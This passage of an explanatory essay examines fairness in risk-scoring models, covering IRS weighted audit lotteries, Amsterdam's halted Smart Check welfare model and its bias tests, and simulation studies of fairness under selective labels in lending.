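The weighted lottery, which Henderson and colleagues call Adaptive Bin Sampling, sorts returns into groups with similar predicted underpayment. The IRS audits more returns in groups with higher predictions, but picks them at random within each group. Suppose 100 risky returns each have a 50 per cent chance of an audit and 900 others each have a 5 per cent chance. The IRS audits about 50 risky returns and finds 25 wrong, and audits about 45 others and finds 2 wrong. Inverse-probability weighting counts each wrong risky return as 2, because it had a 1 in 2 chance of an audit, and each of the other wrong returns as 20, because it had a 1 in 20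 chance. This gives an estimate of 90 wrong returns in 1,000, or 9 per cent. Without weights, the estimate would be 27 in 95, or 28 per cent.

The lottery's error of 0.4 per cent is an average over 20 repetitions. Single estimates were typically out by about 31 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for entirely random audits. Another version of the lottery lowered the typical error to about 25 per cent and still found $40.5 million. An agency that used it would get a correct estimate on average, but might have to wait several years to be confident of it. The study also did not test for bias between ethnic groups. A tenth of 600 audits is 60 a year, which can improve an overall average but is far too few to compare groups whose error rates differ by 2 percentage points.

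### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to remove bias by adjusting the model itself. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model that would select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers had been making that selection, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find faults in a larger share of cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

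The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The city left out age, gender and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how the inputs affect a score. But the labels came from 3,400 past investigations and could carry over the staff's mistakes and prejudices. Suspicious cases were also far more common in those investigations than in the caseworkers' everyday work.

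The city presented its plan in 2021 to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included welfare recipients and their advocates. Their comments led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age, but the council still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients deal with the city, feared that officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls" when the model made a mistake.

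The city first tested the model on about a year of earlier applications, without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, among applicants whose applications had nothing wrong with them, the model flagged 44 per cent of those who were not Dutch and 26 per cent of those who were. However, a larger share of its flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken. It was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

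Different measures of fairness conflict, so the city had to choose one. To spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly, it decided to equalise the percentage of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, which was 13.7 per cent for Dutch applicants and 17.7 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. However, this measure understates the gap for people who had done nothing wrong, because they made up a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants (403 in 1,000, against 530 in 1,000 for Dutch applicants). If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure to 13.7 per cent, the model would still have flagged 34 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26 per cent of the Dutch.

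The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Amsterdam reweighted the training data to correct the model. In an invented example, 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants in the data are marked suspicious. The developer gives each suspicious non-Western applicant a weight of 0.83 and each suspicious Western applicant a weight of 1.25, so each group counts as 50 suspicious cases. Among the unsuspicious cases, the 40 non-Western applicants get a weight of 1.25 and the 60 Western applicants get 0.83. The model is then retrained on data that show no link between nationality and suspicion. Inverse-probability weighting, by contrast, uses the known chance of selection to recover the true rates. Amsterdam's method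 makes the groups' rates more alike whether the original difference came from prejudice or from real mistakes in applications.

Reweighting largely removed the difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the share of flags that were mistaken grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, reported that it treated people more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

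Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Random checks could test for this, but the number needed rises quickly. Dividing applicants by nationality, sex and parenthood gives eight groups, so at 2,200 checks per group the city would need 17,600, about half the number of its welfare recipients.

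### The 2023 pilot

The city tried the reweighted model on live applications for about three months in 2023 (June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, April to July according to the Algorithm Register). The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and enforcement staff checked each flagged application before a full investigation.

The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also increased the number of investigations, although its flags were hardly more likely to be right than those of the old process.

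Some of the reversal could be due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 18 per cent of 800 men and 22 per cent of 800 women, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points, as large as the difference. Reweighting may also have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones. The pilot tested one model for three months, which is too little to tell these explanations apart.

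Lighthouse Reports thinks investigations rose because the threshold was too low. As a rough calculation, suppose half of the training cases were suspicious, but only 7 per cent of real applications deserve an investigation. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44 in the training data. Among real applications, the odds would be 56 × 7 to 44 × 93, which is a probability of about 9 per cent. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, so the extra investigations are weak evidence of whether a better-adjusted model would have worked. A higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the bias.

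Accounts of the results also conflict. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports gives a less favourable account, based on totals the city calculated by running the journalists' code. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European privacy law prevented officials from sharing individual records. When the city ran the code, it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain, because Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process.

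On either account, the city could not show that Smart Check was fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, though he and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

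Amsterdam then went back to the caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated. But she and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its own distrust of recipients. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

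### Fairness over many rounds of retraining

Smart Check's pilot was too short to show whether a corrected model stays fair once its own selections become training data. Researchers have studied this in simulations, mostly of bank lending, where a bank gets repayment data only for the people it lends to.

Selective labels can also distort fairness tests. One common test compares the share of creditworthy applicants that a bank accepts in each group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that if the bank counts only the applicants it accepted, the share is always 100 per cent, so the test never shows a gap. A fraud office would make the same mistake if it used only inspected claims to calculate what share of wrong claims it had inspected.

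One proposed remedy is to predict the missing outcomes, correct the predictions with inverse-probability weighting, and train the lending program to avoid completely excluding any kind of applicant. In a simulation, this reduced the gap between groups to 3 percentage points, compared with 30 to 41 points for four methods that ignored the missing outcomes, but it also cut the lender's profit by about 60 per cent. In a simulation of school admissions, no method brought the gap below 5 points, even one that had access to every outcome.

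The method works only if people like those the lender now rejects previously had some chance of being accepted. A fraud office would therefore have to inspect some claims with low scores. A court would have to release some defendants who look dangerous, which is much harder to defend.

Approving groups at equal rates may also fail to give them equal outcomes. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates a lending market in which people gradually stop applying if the bank often rejects their group. When the bank aimed to approve equally creditworthy men and women at equal rates, it met the target early and then behaved much like a lender seeking only profit. Between 15 and 26 per cent of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the bank aimed for equal wealth instead, the wealth gap closed, nearly everyone got a loan, and the bank kept two-thirds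 of its maximum profit.

That result depends on the simulation's generous assumption that borrowers who default lose nothing, while those who repay grow richer, so lending to more people can't hurt them. In reality, a bad loan can leave someone in debt or damage their credit record. She and colleagues included that damage in their simulation of lending, and found that the gap in approval rates grew less under a rule that maximised profit than under one that equalised opportunity. Their measure counts only how much the gap grows, so a rule that begins with a large gap can still do well on it. Both studies found that a rule designed to be fair in each decision can have unfair results later, but they don't establish which alternative an agency should choose.

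*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* proposes a way for a lender to retrain its model without accepting applicants at random. For each rejected applicant, the method estimates the highest and lowest plausible chance of repayment from the most similar accepted applicants. It then trains the next model to do well even if the least favourable value is true. Over 400 simulated rounds, this came closer than any rival method to the model the lender would have reached with complete information. Adding data from earlier rounds to ordinary retraining made almost no difference.

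To set those limits, the lender has to know how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar people. It can't learn this from accepted applicants alone if it uses a fixed threshold. In the main experiments, the researchers assumed the lender already knew the figure. In a further experiment, they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.
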